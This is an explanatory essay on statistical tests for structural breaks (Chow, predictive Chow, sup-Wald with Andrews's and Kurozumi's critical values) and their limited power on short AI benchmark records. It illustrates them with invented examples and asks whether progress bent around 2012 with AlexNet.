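# Structural break tests on short AI benchmark records, and what they can say about 2012

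## What a break in a benchmark record would look like

A structural break is a change in a regression's parameters at some date. For a trend line, those parameters are the level and slope, and a break means that no single straight line describes the whole series. Economists built tests for such breaks to check whether a relationship estimated on one period still held in the next. According to the econometrician Hansen (1992), Gregory Chow apparently devised the first such test for time series in 1960.

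People who study progress in AI would like to use these tests to check the popular claim that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, changed the long-run trends in machine performance around 2012. But their data series are short, often ten to twenty results at irregular dates, and much of the theory behind the tests assumes far longer ones.

### The record and the date

A benchmark is a fixed dataset plus a score, such as the share of photographs that a program labels correctly. Many teams publish scores on the same benchmark over the years, and most of those scores do not beat the best one so far. The state-of-the-art record is the dated sequence of results on one benchmark that each beat every earlier published result. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives nearly the same rule in symbols: a point lies on the frontier if no point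 with a smaller x has a larger y. With x as the date, the two rules differ only over ties.

Plotted as accuracy over time, a benchmark record rises in steps and never falls. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, only 51% of which had results from three or more dates. They then sorted by shape the 1,079 trajectories that had at least five entries over at least a year. Of these, 460 grew steadily, 378 rose early and then plateaued, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a burst. The last shape is roughly what people mean by a break. But a test has to show how often such a burst would appear by chance in a series with a constant trend, and sorting curves by shape doesn't show this.

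The 2012 date comes from the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest begun in 2010 in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes of object. AlexNet, a deep neural network from Toronto, won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues call that year a "turning point" for large-scale object recognition. This one contest came to stand for a whole field partly because, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts, computer vision researchers already treated ImageNet as a measure of progress in general.

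### One line, and two ways to break it

The starting point is a straight line through the record:

y = a + bt + error

Here y is the score, t is the date in years, a is the level at t = 0, and b is the progress per year. The error term is the difference between the score and the line. Because t is a calendar date rather than the result's position in the sequence, a two-year gap between results counts as twelve times as long as a two-month gap.

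Now suppose that something happens at date T. Let D be 0 before T and 1 from T onwards, and add two terms:

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + error

*Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for medical studies, such as a comparison of a hospital's infection rates before and after it changes its cleaning routine in a known month. The coefficient c is the level shift, a one-time jump after which the old slope continues. The coefficient d is the slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress.

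The difference is easiest to see when the old line is extended past T as a dashed line, as *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* does in its diagram of the model. The dashed line is the counterfactual, the path the series would have followed without the interruption. With a level shift alone, the new line runs parallel to the dashed one, c above it. With a slope change alone, the two lines meet at T and then move apart by d every year. With both, the series jumps at T and its slope also changes.

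(Subtracting T inside the last term looks fussy, but it matters. Without it, c would measure the gap between the two lines at t = 0, which for calendar dates is the year zero. A gentle kink of 0.1 a year in 2012, with no jump at all, would then come with a "level shift" of about −201.)

"Deep learning bent the curve" is a claim about d, the change in slope, while AlexNet's margin of victory is, on its face, evidence about c, the jump. The two are hard to tell apart soon after the event, because a jump of 0.5 and a slope change of 0.1 a year put the series at the same height above the old line five years later. They differ in the path before and after that point, so a record needs several results well after the event, as well as results before it. *The performance of interrupted time series designs with a limited number* puts the bare minimum at two measurements on each side, since one point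 does not determine a slope. ImageNet had held two contests before AlexNet, so it just meets that minimum on the earlier side. But two measurements on each side are too few for a test, because a model with four coefficients fits four points exactly and leaves no way to estimate the noise.

### The scale decides what counts as straight

All of this assumes that progress without a break would follow a straight line, which depends on the units. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a rising accuracy curve must eventually flatten, however fast the technology improves. The blogger srconstantin had argued from shrinking yearly gains in percentage points that image recognition was slowing down. She withdrew the claim in *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) after replotting the data as the negative logarithm of the error rate. On that scale, an error rate that falls by a constant fraction each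 year becomes a straight line. Five of her six image benchmarks showed a clear upward trend, with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as the possible exception.

A made-up benchmark shows how much the choice matters. Its error rate starts at 40% and halves every three years.

| Year | Error | Accuracy | −ln(error) | Logit of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 1.61 | 1.39 |
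| 6 | 10% | 90% | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| 9 | 5% | 95% | 3.00 | 2.94 |

Suppose the error rate halves at each step, from 40% to 20%, 10% and then 5%. On the log scale every step is 0.69, so there is no break. In raw accuracy the steps are 20, 10 and 5 points, and with a long enough record of this kind, a test would indicate a slowdown.

The last column uses the logit, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which is ln(s/(100 − s)) for a score of s percent. Near the top of the range, it barely differs from −ln(error). But a climb from 1% to 10% accuracy raises the logit by 2.4 while barely changing the log error, so the logit is the better choice for benchmarks that start out almost impossible.

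There is also a theoretical case for the logit scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a system's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If capability grows linearly with time, the logit of the score is then a straight line in time. The S is steeper when the questions vary less in difficulty, so if they are all about equally hard, steady growth in capability takes the score from near zero to near full marks in a short time, which looks like a burst in raw points. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) provides some support from prediction. It tried seven transformations of benchmark scores with twelve methods for filling in missing ones, and its best full-coverage predictor used the logit scale.

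*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) bases its argument about log error on scaling laws, the empirical patterns in which a neural network's loss falls as a power of the computation C used to train it. When errors are rare, the error rate is then roughly kC^(−α) for constants k and α, so log(1/error) is linear in log C. If computation grows by a constant percentage a year, log error falls along a straight line over time.

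A hidden floor or ceiling on benchmark scores can distort the trend on either scale. Ho and colleagues point out that guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect system below 100%. Suppose that 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and that the avoidable part of the error halves from 20% to 10% to 5%. The measured error then falls from 25% to 15% to 10%, which appears as a slowdown on the log scale entirely because of the mistakes in the key.

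Pass-or-fail scoring can produce the opposite illusion, making smooth progress look like a break. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a case where an underlying score rises smoothly with model size, but a pass-or-fail mark jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses a threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many seemingly sudden abilities of language models arise this way. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also relays the reply that even on a continuous scale, a move from below the baseline to above it can be a jump of practical importance. For a break test, the dispute is about which measure to use as y. Sparse data add to the problem on any scale, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that five points spread over many orders of magnitude can make a smooth process look discontinuous.

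The size of AlexNet's jump depends on the scale used to measure error. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a case study in the research group AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in technology, measured how far the 2012 result was ahead of the earlier trend, in years of progress at the earlier rate. It was three years ahead on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal. AI Impacts had only two years of earlier data and judged the shape of the prior curve "entirely ambiguous", so we can't tell from the data which figure is right. The log and logit are reasonable defaults, but a break that appears on only one of them is suspect.

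### How a test can go wrong

A break test starts from the null hypothesis that the trend did not change. For a benchmark, the null might be that the error rate fell by the same percentage every year from 2000 to 2020, apart from noise. The test rejects the null, and so finds a break, when the data would be surprising if the null were true.

The size of a test is the probability that it finds a break when there is none. A test with 5% size, run on a hundred benchmarks whose trends never changed, will find a break in about five of them. Power is the probability that the test finds a break of a given magnitude when there is one. If the rate of progress doubled on a hundred benchmarks, a test with 80% power against a doubling would find the break in about eighty. Hansen's ideal is a test of known size with the greatest possible power for that size, though he adds that such tests rarely exist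 in practice. The main worry with short records is low power, because a low-power test that finds no break is very weak evidence that there was none.

Much of a test's power to detect a break depends on the residual scatter σ, the standard deviation of the results around their trend line. If error rates typically land about 20% above or below the trend, σ is about 0.2 on the natural-log scale. A level shift of 0.5, which cuts the error rate by about 40%, is two and a half times that scatter and fairly easy to see. On a benchmark with a σ of 0.5, the same improvement is no bigger than the typical scatter.

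Serial correlation is dependence between successive residuals. Suppose a team publishes an unusually good system along with its code, and the next three records are variants of it. All four results then sit above the trend line for the same reason. Turner and colleagues write this as error(t) = ρ × error(t − 1) + fresh noise, where ρ is the share of each deviation that carries over to the next result. When ρ is positive, methods that ignore it give standard errors that are too small, because they treat those four results as independent evidence. For estimating a simple average, fifteen points with a ρ of 0.5 carry about as much information as five independent ones.

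### Three claims about 2012

People who say that deep learning changed the trend in 2012 are making three claims: that something changed, that it changed in 2012, and that deep learning changed it. Break tests address only the first two, which need different procedures. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests for a break of unknown timing and methods for estimating its date as separate innovations. The stability tests in Hansen's 1992 paper check only whether the parameters stayed constant, and he notes that they are not designed to find the date of a break.

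Even the claim that something changed requires care. Hansen warns that rejecting the hypothesis of no break frequently points to a badly specified model, such as one that omits an important variable. For benchmarks, the wrong scale is an obvious candidate for such an error. Choosing the break date after seeing the data is another problem. Hansen's example is the 1974 oil shock, which economists "know" slowed growth because they had already seen the slowdown that followed. People likewise picked 2012 after looking at the ImageNet results, so those results cannot provide a clean test of that date.

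A date and a slope can't establish the causal claim, because other things changed at about the same time. A chart of 121 leading machine-learning systems in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) shows growth in training computation speeding up around 2010. Under the scaling formula above, faster growth in computation steepens the log-error line even without new algorithmic ideas, though the formula describes neural networks and applying it to earlier methods is a stretch. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that without enough computing power, neural networks could not have reached their present performance even if the data had existed earlier. On that view, it makes little sense to credit the hardware or the method alone, since AlexNet's designers needed both.

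The contest was also changing. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and only 639 of the 1,000 object classes appeared in all five contests from 2010 to 2014. More entrants mean more chances at a record, and different classes can make the test easier or harder.

The best evidence that deep learning mattered in 2012 is the gap that year between AlexNet and its rivals, which labelled the same test images for the same contest. Changes in the test from one year to the next cannot explain that gap. A break test on the state-of-the-art record doesn't use this comparison, because the record leaves out the runner-up.

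## Testing for a break at a date fixed in advance: the Chow test

Suppose someone chooses 2012 as the break date before looking at a benchmark's results. The Chow test compares the fit of one straight line through the whole record with the fit of two lines, one for the results before 2012 and one for the results from 2012 onwards. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can coincide, so the test checks whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain.

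### From residuals to F

The residual sum of squares of a line is the total of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Write S for this sum when one line covers all n points, and S₁ and S₂ for the sums around the separate earlier and later lines. The test statistic is

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

The numerator is the drop in squared error from splitting the line, divided by the two coefficients the split adds, a second intercept and a second slope. The denominator is the remaining squared error divided by its degrees of freedom, the n points minus the four fitted coefficients. It estimates σ², the residual variance. If the trend never changed, each extra coefficient still removes about σ² of noise on average, so the numerator also estimates σ² and F tends to be near 1. A real break makes the numerator larger but does not change the denominator.

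With no break, F follows an F distribution with 2 and n − 4 degrees of freedom, and the test rejects when F exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution. Dufour (1980), in *Dummy Variables and Predictive Tests for Structural Change*, assumes that the errors are normal and independent, with the same variance before and after the break. Under those assumptions the distribution is exact for any n greater than 4, so having only ten results does not by itself invalidate the test. Independence is probably the least plausible assumption for benchmarks, because successive records often build on the same system.

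Hansen describes Chow's 1960 test as a straightforward application of the analysis of covariance, which the statistician Ronald Fisher had introduced in 1922. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chow Test*, students in the 1960s found Chow's paper hard to follow, until the economist Franklin Fisher showed in 1970 that Chow's tests were all ordinary F tests. One of the equivalent calculations Hansen lists is to fit a single regression with a level shift c and a slope change d, and test whether both are zero.

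Here is an invented record of twelve results, one a year, measured as −ln(error):

| 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

(Two of the values dip below an earlier one, which a true state-of-the-art record never does. The dips keep the arithmetic simple and the noise visible.)

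A single line rises by 0.140 a year and has S = 0.1513. The line through the first six points rises by 0.089 a year, with S₁ = 0.0377, and the line through the last six rises by 0.183 a year, with S₂ = 0.0349. So

F = [(0.1513 − 0.0726) / 2] / [0.0726 / 8] = 0.0394 / 0.00907 = 4.34

The 5% critical value with 2 and 8 degrees of freedom is 4.46, and the p-value is 0.053. The test narrowly fails to reject the hypothesis of no break, even though the fitted rate of progress doubled in 2012.

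Part of the trouble is that the F test covers a jump and a slope change together. The fitted jump in 2012 is only 0.08, so its coefficient mostly fits noise. A t test on the slope change alone finds a significant change of 0.094 a year, with a standard error of 0.032 and a t of 2.93, well above the critical value of 2.31. To detect a pure slope change with 80% power, the F test needs the change to be about a tenth larger than the t test does in a long series, and about a fifth larger with ten points. Since "deep learning bent the curve" is a claim about slope, the t test seems the better choice. But the analyst has to choose before seeing the results, because running both tests and reporting the favourable one pushes the false-alarm rate above 5%.

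### When one side is too short for a line

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, posed a slightly more general question: do some additional observations belong to the same regression as the earlier ones? There may be too few additional observations to fit a second line. In that case one can fit a line to the n₁ earlier results only, and see how badly the n₂ later ones spoil the fit when they join it:

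F = [(S − S₁) / n₂] / [S₁ / (n₁ − 2)]

This is the predictive version of the test, with n₂ and n₁ − 2 degrees of freedom. *Chow Tests*, a documentation page for the statistics software SAS, prescribes this version when either segment has fewer points than the line has coefficients.

With a single new result, the predictive test is the same as checking whether that result falls inside the earlier line's prediction interval. Suppose the invented record stopped in 2012. The first six points predict 1.06 for that year, an error rate of about 35%, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.69 to 1.43. The record's 2012 value, 1.2, is well inside. Only a system with an error rate below about 24% would have counted as a break. The interval is wide, even though the six points lie close to their line, because six points are too few to extrapolate from precisely. The predictive test also needs at least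 three earlier results, one more than ImageNet had before AlexNet.

Dufour showed that the same F can be obtained from a regression with a separate dummy variable for each later observation, equal to 1 for that observation and 0 for all others. The t statistics on the dummies then indicate which later observations don't fit the earlier relationship. He applied this to the St. Louis equation, which relates changes in American output to changes in the money stock and government spending. With the data split at the start of 1970, both versions of the Chow test rejected stability at the 5% level. But only 2 of the 28 later quarters clearly departed from the earlier relationship, and without those two, neither test rejected stability.

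With a benchmark, too, one or two freak results could easily produce a significant F without any lasting change in the trend, so it is worth checking whether the break is still significant without them.

The predictive test checks for any departure from the old line, including erratic ones that no second line would describe. This breadth can reduce its power. Hansen notes that Chow expected the predictive test to be less powerful than the two-line test once the later segment had more points than coefficients, but Dufour cites work from 1978 in which it could be more powerful even then. The two-line model is more natural for a lasting change of slope with a decent number of results on both sides.

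### How large a break has to be

The minimum detectable break is the smallest break that a test with 5% size detects with a stated power, here 80%. It depends on the standard error of the estimated break and on how many standard errors the true break must span to reach that power.

If a record has no trend and its level shifts at the midpoint, the estimated shift is the mean of the later n/2 results minus the mean of the earlier n/2. Each mean has variance σ²/(n/2), so the difference has variance 4σ²/n and a standard error of 2σ/√n.

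Now suppose the record has a trend with the same slope before and after the break. The later results are then higher partly because of the trend, so the regression must estimate the trend and the jump together. For evenly spaced dates and a central break, a straight line in time accounts for three quarters of the variation in the before/after indicator D, and only the remaining quarter helps to estimate the jump. The variance of the estimated jump is four times as large as it would be without a trend term, and the standard error doubles to 4σ/√n.

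The same factor appears in education research. In a regression discontinuity design, pupils or schools on one side of a cutoff score get a programme and the others don't, so the score corresponds to the date here. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) gives a variance factor of 4.00 for evenly spread scores with the cutoff in the middle.

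For a slope change, fit a line to each half separately. Dates spread evenly over a length of L/2 have a variance of L²/48, so the slope of each half has variance

σ² / [(n/2)(L²/48)] = 96σ² / (nL²)

The difference between two such slopes has twice this variance, so its standard error is √192·σ/(L√n), or about 13.9σ/(L√n). Doubling the length of the record, L, halves the error, while doubling the number of results, n, cuts it by only about 30%.

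A slope change in units per year is awkward to compare with a jump, but it can be converted into a bend, the height of the new line above the extended old one at the end of the record. For a break at the midpoint, a slope change of d produces a bend of dL/2, with a standard error of about 6.9σ/√n, 1.7 times that of a level shift.

The remaining ingredient is the multiplier. With ten results and three fitted coefficients there are 7 degrees of freedom, and an estimate has to be 2.36 standard errors from zero to be significant. For 80% of estimates to clear that bar, the true break must lie about another 0.90 standard errors beyond it. The total is 3.26, which is also the figure that the Institute of Education Sciences tabulates for 7 degrees of freedom. Multiplying through gives:

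| Results (n) | Multiplier | Smallest detectable level shift | Smallest detectable bend by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.26 | 4.1σ | 7.1σ |
| 15 | 3.05 | 3.2σ | 5.5σ |
| 20 | 2.97 | 2.7σ | 4.6σ |

These figures are approximate because the formulas add two t values instead of using the exact noncentral t distribution, which makes almost no difference, and treat the dates as a continuous spread. Least squares on n separate, evenly spaced dates gives 4.2σ, 3.2σ and 2.7σ for the level shift, and 6.6σ, 5.1σ and 4.4σ for the bend if L runs from the first result to the last. The table therefore slightly overstates the smallest detectable bend. It also assumes that each break occurs alone. Allowing for a jump while testing the slope uses one more degree of freedom, which raises the ten-point bend from 7.1σ to 7.3σ.

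These thresholds are high. Take a benchmark with a σ of 0.2 on the log-error scale. With ten results, a jump has to cut the error rate by about 56% at a stroke to reach 80% power, and with twenty results by about 42%. (AlexNet's error rate was about 37% below that of the runner-up.)

Slope changes are even harder to detect. Suppose the error rate on the same benchmark was falling by 10% a year and the record spans ten years. For a change to be detectable with 80% power, the error rate would have to start falling by about 32% a year with ten results, or 25% with twenty. If deep learning doubled the rate of progress on the log scale, a t test on the slope change would detect the change about 18% of the time with ten results and 36% with twenty, even with every assumption satisfied.

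Simulations give results similar to the table's. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, generated 10,000 artificial series for each combination of settings. With 20 points, a break in the middle and a serial correlation of 0.5, 80% power required a level shift of 3, which is 30% of the baseline of 10. The fresh noise at each point had a standard deviation of 1, so the shift was three standard deviations, compared with 2.7σ in the table. The comparison is only rough because the table assumes independent errors.

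*The performance of interrupted time series designs*, however, concludes that interrupted time series analyses do not always need many time points. This is compatible with the formulas, because detection depends on the size of the break relative to σ. With eight points, a level shift of 5σ is detectable. I think the question for benchmarks is whether breaks this large are plausible, and a doubling of progress on a noisy benchmark is much smaller.

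Nobody can collect more results from 2009, so it is worth computing a test's power before interpreting its result. In *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis*, McLeod and Vingilis (2005) recommend power calculations when time series data are expensive or difficult to collect.

### Uneven dates

Real records are rarely even, and 2012 is rarely in the middle. Consider a benchmark with results in 2009, 2010 and 2011, followed by results in 2012, 2013, 2014, mid-2014, 2015, mid-2015, 2016, 2017 and 2020. It has twelve results over eleven years, just like the invented record above, but only three of them come before 2012. The standard errors for a break in 2012 are:

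| Quantity estimated | Even dates, 2006–2017 | Uneven dates, 2009–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift, same slope throughout | 1.17σ | 1.02σ |
| Level shift, slope free to change | 1.18σ | 1.64σ |
| Slope change per year, no jump allowed | 0.33σ | 0.45σ |
| Slope change per year, jump allowed | 0.34σ | 0.72σ |

The last row matters most for the 2012 claim. The standard error of the slope change more than doubles when the dates are uneven. If the error rate was falling by 10% a year before the break and σ is 0.2, the test has 80% power only if the decline speeds up to about 28% a year with the even dates, or 43% a year with the uneven ones. If σ were known from elsewhere, four results spread evenly over the eleven years would give a more precise estimate of the slope change than these twelve do.

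Almost all of the extra error comes from the three early results, which span only two years and so give only a rough estimate of the old slope. Even with an unlimited number of later results, the standard error would stay above 0.70σ. A benchmark that started in 2009 or 2010 therefore remains limited as evidence about 2012, however long people keep using it. The crowding of results into 2014–2016 is a smaller problem, but those results also add less information than you might expect from their number, because points close together in time barely help to estimate a slope.

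Assuming there was no jump would reduce the error to 0.45σ, because the two lines would have to meet in 2012 and the data on each side would help to fix both. That assumption is risky here because AlexNet won by a famously large margin that year. If there was a jump, part of it will appear as a slope change in a model that leaves it out.

For a level shift with a common slope, the uneven dates do no harm, because an off-centre D is less correlated with the date. The Institute of Education Sciences' variance factor for evenly spread scores falls from 4.00 with the cutoff in the middle to 2.29 with a quarter of the sample on one side, which more than offsets the precision lost to the uneven split. Similarly, in Linden's simulations, moving the break from the middle of the series to one third or two thirds of the way through raised the slope change needed for 80% power but left the level shift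 needed about the same.

### No bend, or too little data

When a test doesn't reject, a confidence interval for the slope change helps distinguish a steady trend from a record with too few results to show a break. The interval is the estimate plus or minus the standard error times the critical t value with n − 4 degrees of freedom.

On two invented benchmarks, −ln(error) was rising by 0.1 a year before 2012, and the estimated slope change is 0.02 a year, which is not significant. The first benchmark has 20 results over twelve years and a σ of 0.1, which gives a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.07. A doubling of the rate of progress would be a slope change of 0.1, so these data count against a doubling. The second has 10 results over six years and a σ of 0.3, which gives an interval from −0.52 to 0.56. This interval is compatible with a doubling, a fivefold speed-up or a complete stop in progress.

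Every interval has some width, so "no bend" can only mean no bend larger than the interval allows. Anyone arguing that 2012 made no difference has to say how large a bend would have mattered, preferably before computing the interval. A doubling seems a reasonable threshold to me, though people who think of deep learning as a revolution may have something bigger in mind. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* (Beard, Brown and Shahab, 2025) offers simulation software that researchers can use to find the smallest effect an existing series could reveal, given its length, noise and serial correlation.

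In the worked example's twelve-point series, the earlier slope is 0.09 a year, and the interval for the change in slope runs from 0.02 to 0.17 a year. If the errors meet the assumptions, progress sped up to between about 1.2 and 2.9 times its earlier rate.

### The date has to come from somewhere else

All of these calculations assume that the break date was chosen independently of the series. Analysts commonly plot the data first and then test the most promising date, but Hansen objects that the usual critical values no longer apply in that case. Those values describe how large F gets by chance at one fixed date. Even if the trend never changed, an analyst who looks for a break will pick the date where the noise looks most like one.

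The worked example shows how much room this leaves. Here is F for the same twelve numbers at every break year that leaves at least three results on each side:

| Break year | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.11 | 5.65 | 4.44 | 4.34 | 3.94 | 5.97 | 1.77 |

The critical value is 4.46 in each case. An analyst who fixed 2012 in advance would not reject the hypothesis of no break. An analyst who chose 2014 after seeing the step up in the plot would get a p-value of 0.026 and report a break. If the seven tests were independent, at least one would give a false positive about 30% of the time. They share the same data, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

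Hansen discusses three alternatives. Splitting the series at its midpoint keeps the critical values valid, but the date is arbitrary and the test is likely to have low power against breaks elsewhere. Computing F at every date and taking the largest value is sound if the critical values account for the search. Taking the date from a known event is also legitimate, but only if the researcher can argue that the choice of event was independent of the series.

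For 2012, this last condition depends on the benchmark. It fails on ImageNet, and probably on other image benchmarks where the same systems later took the lead. The date is fairer for a speech or translation benchmark, for example, as long as nobody picked that benchmark because its curve visibly bends. Even then, deep learning may have reached the field a few years later, in which case a test at 2012 loses power because it tests the wrong year. Moving the date to fit the curve would bring back Hansen's problem, so any allowance for a delay has to come from the field's history, e.g. the year its researchers first entered a neural network.

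## Searching for one unknown date: the sup-Wald test and Andrews's critical values

The sup-Wald test lets an analyst search a whole record for the most likely break date, and raises the critical value to make up for the search. "Sup" is short for supremum, which for a finite list of numbers is just the largest one. The Wald statistic W is the Chow F multiplied by the number of coefficients that may change. For a line whose intercept and slope may both change, this gives

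W = 2F = (n − 4)(S − S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ + S₂)

where S, S₁ and S₂ are the same sums of squared residuals as in the Chow test.

### The procedure

1. Choose the trimming, the share of results at each end of the record where the test does not look for a break.
2. At every remaining date, fit two lines and compute W.
3. Take the largest W.
4. Compare it with a critical value that allows for the number of dates searched.

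According to *estat sbsingle*, the manual entry for this test in the statistics program Stata, Andrews recommends trimming 15% from each end when the researcher has no better information, and Stata does this by default.

Here is W for the invented twelve-point record of the last section, with at least two results on each side of the break:

| Break year | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
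|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 6.3 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The sup-Wald statistic is 11.94, at 2014. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, point out that the date with the largest W is also the date at which the two lines fit with the least squared error, so the search also estimates the break date. The estimate is poor here because W is almost as high at 2010. The data barely distinguish a break two years before 2012 from one two years after.

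### Why the chi-square table no longer applies

In a long series with a break date fixed in advance, W follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each coefficient that may change. The 5% critical values are 3.84 for one coefficient and 5.99 for two. The usual proof assumes that every parameter has a true value under the null hypothesis, and that its estimate converges to that value as data accumulate.

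When there is no break, the break date has no true value. Setting c and d to zero in the equation y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + error removes T, so every T describes an unbroken trend equally well. More data do not help to locate the date, and the estimate falls wherever the noise looks most like a break. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (1993) gives this as the reason his test statistics have nonstandard distributions.

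The replacement is easiest to see in a series that has no trend and can only shift its level. Let C be the running total of the first k results' deviations from the overall mean, and let λ = k/n be the fraction of the record covered so far. Comparing the mean before that point with the mean after it gives

W(λ) = [C / (σ√n)]² / [λ(1 − λ)]

If the level never changed, C wanders like a random walk, except that it must end at zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. In a long series, the path of C/(σ√n) approaches a Brownian bridge, a continuous random path tied to zero at both ends. At any single λ, W(λ) still has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. But the sup-Wald statistic is the maximum of the whole W(λ) curve, and its 5% critical value is the value this maximum exceeds 5% of the time when there is no break. When several coefficients may change, W(λ) sums the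 squares of several independent bridges (Anatolyev and Kosenok, 2009, *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*).

The formula also shows why the test needs trimming. Near either end of the record, λ(1 − λ) is close to zero, and W depends on the average of only a handful of results. Each time the short segment doubles in length, half of its results are new, so noise has another, partly independent chance to produce a large W. A longer series allows more doublings and therefore more of these chances. Hidalgo and Seo, in *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample*, credit Andrews with showing that the untrimmed statistic grows without limit as the series gets longer, so no fixed critical value would work.

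### From Quandt's idea to a usable table

In 1960, the same year as Chow's paper, Richard Quandt proposed taking the largest statistic over all dates. He used the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are with and without a break. It behaves much like W when the errors are independent. The Stata manual calls a 1987 paper by R. B. Davies the seminal treatment of tests in which a parameter exists only under the alternative. According to Casini and Perron, work on Quandt's problem culminated in Andrews's 1993 paper, which covered a wide class of models and provided a table of critical values.

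Climatologists met the same problem when looking for undocumented jumps in weather records. One paper, whose abstract appears on a British Antarctic Survey software page, showed that the two-line regressions then in use were biased towards finding too many changepoints, and offered a revised method.

Andrews obtained his critical values by simulating random paths 10,000 times. The economist Richard Zeckhauser later noticed that the column for eight coefficients was wrong. Andrews (2003), a corrigendum, reported that a nominal 5% test using that column had a false-alarm rate of 8.4%, and recomputed the whole table with 100,000 simulations. The error did not affect the columns for one and two coefficients.

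Some of the corrected 5% values are below. The last column is a calculation from the one-coefficient values.

| Part of the record searched | One coefficient | Two coefficients | Guaranteed power against a break that a known-date test finds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date fixed in advance | 3.84 | 5.99 | 80% |
| Middle 2% | 4.60 | 6.99 | 74% |
| Middle 10% | 5.65 | 8.25 | 66% |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 | 10.78 | 50% |
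| Middle 70% (15% trimming) | 8.68 | 11.72 | 44% |
| Middle 90% (5% trimming) | 9.71 | 12.80 | 38% |

(The first row holds the exact chi-square values. Andrews's simulations for a single date at the midpoint gave 3.79 and 5.97, which shows roughly how accurate they are.)

Anatolyev and Kosenok computed the same values numerically rather than by simulation and got slightly higher ones, 8.86 and 11.87 at 15% trimming. A simulated path moves in separate steps, so it can miss a peak between them. The difference hardly matters in practice. Interpolation in their table gives a false-alarm rate of about 5.4% for an analyst who uses 8.68.

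### What the search costs

Suppose the test involves one coefficient and the series is long. A test at a known date has 80% power when the true break is 2.80 standard errors from zero. Searching for an unknown date with 15% trimming raises the critical value from 3.84 to 8.68, or from 1.96 to 2.95 standard errors. This threshold is 0.15 standard errors above the expected value of the estimate at the true date, so that estimate exceeds it 44% of the time.

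The full search has somewhat more than 44% power, because the statistic at a neighbouring date may exceed the critical value when the statistic at the true date does not. It still has much less power than the known-date test. To guarantee 80% power again, the break would have to be 35% larger, or there would have to be about 1.8 times as many results in the same period.

The table also shows that even a search of only the middle tenth of a long record lowers the guaranteed power from 80% to 66%. This is still much better than 44%, so an analyst who can justify a short window in advance should use it. For deep learning, the window might run from 2012 to the year neural networks reached the field.

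### When the regressor is time itself

Andrews's table does not apply to a trend line. Its critical values rely on the assumption that any stretch of the record contains information about the coefficients in proportion to its length. An intercept satisfies this, because half of the results contain half of the information about an average. So do explanatory variables that fluctuate around a stable level, such as the inflation rate in many economic models. A time trend does not, because t rises throughout the record. If t runs from 0 to 1, the first half of an evenly spaced record contributes only an eighth of the sum of t², so the statistics at different dates are correlated differently and their maximum has a different distribution.

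Vogelsang (1997), in *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, extended the sup-Wald test and its relatives to regressions with a trend. Kurozumi (2014), in *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors*, showed that the critical values generally depend on the regressors, and tabulated them for a linear trend. When the intercept and slope may both change, the 5% critical value at 15% trimming is 12.80, compared with 11.72 in Andrews's table. It rises to 13.32 at 10% trimming and 13.70 at 5% trimming. Kurozumi simulated paths of 1,000 steps, fewer than Andrews's 3,600, so these values are probably slightly low as well.

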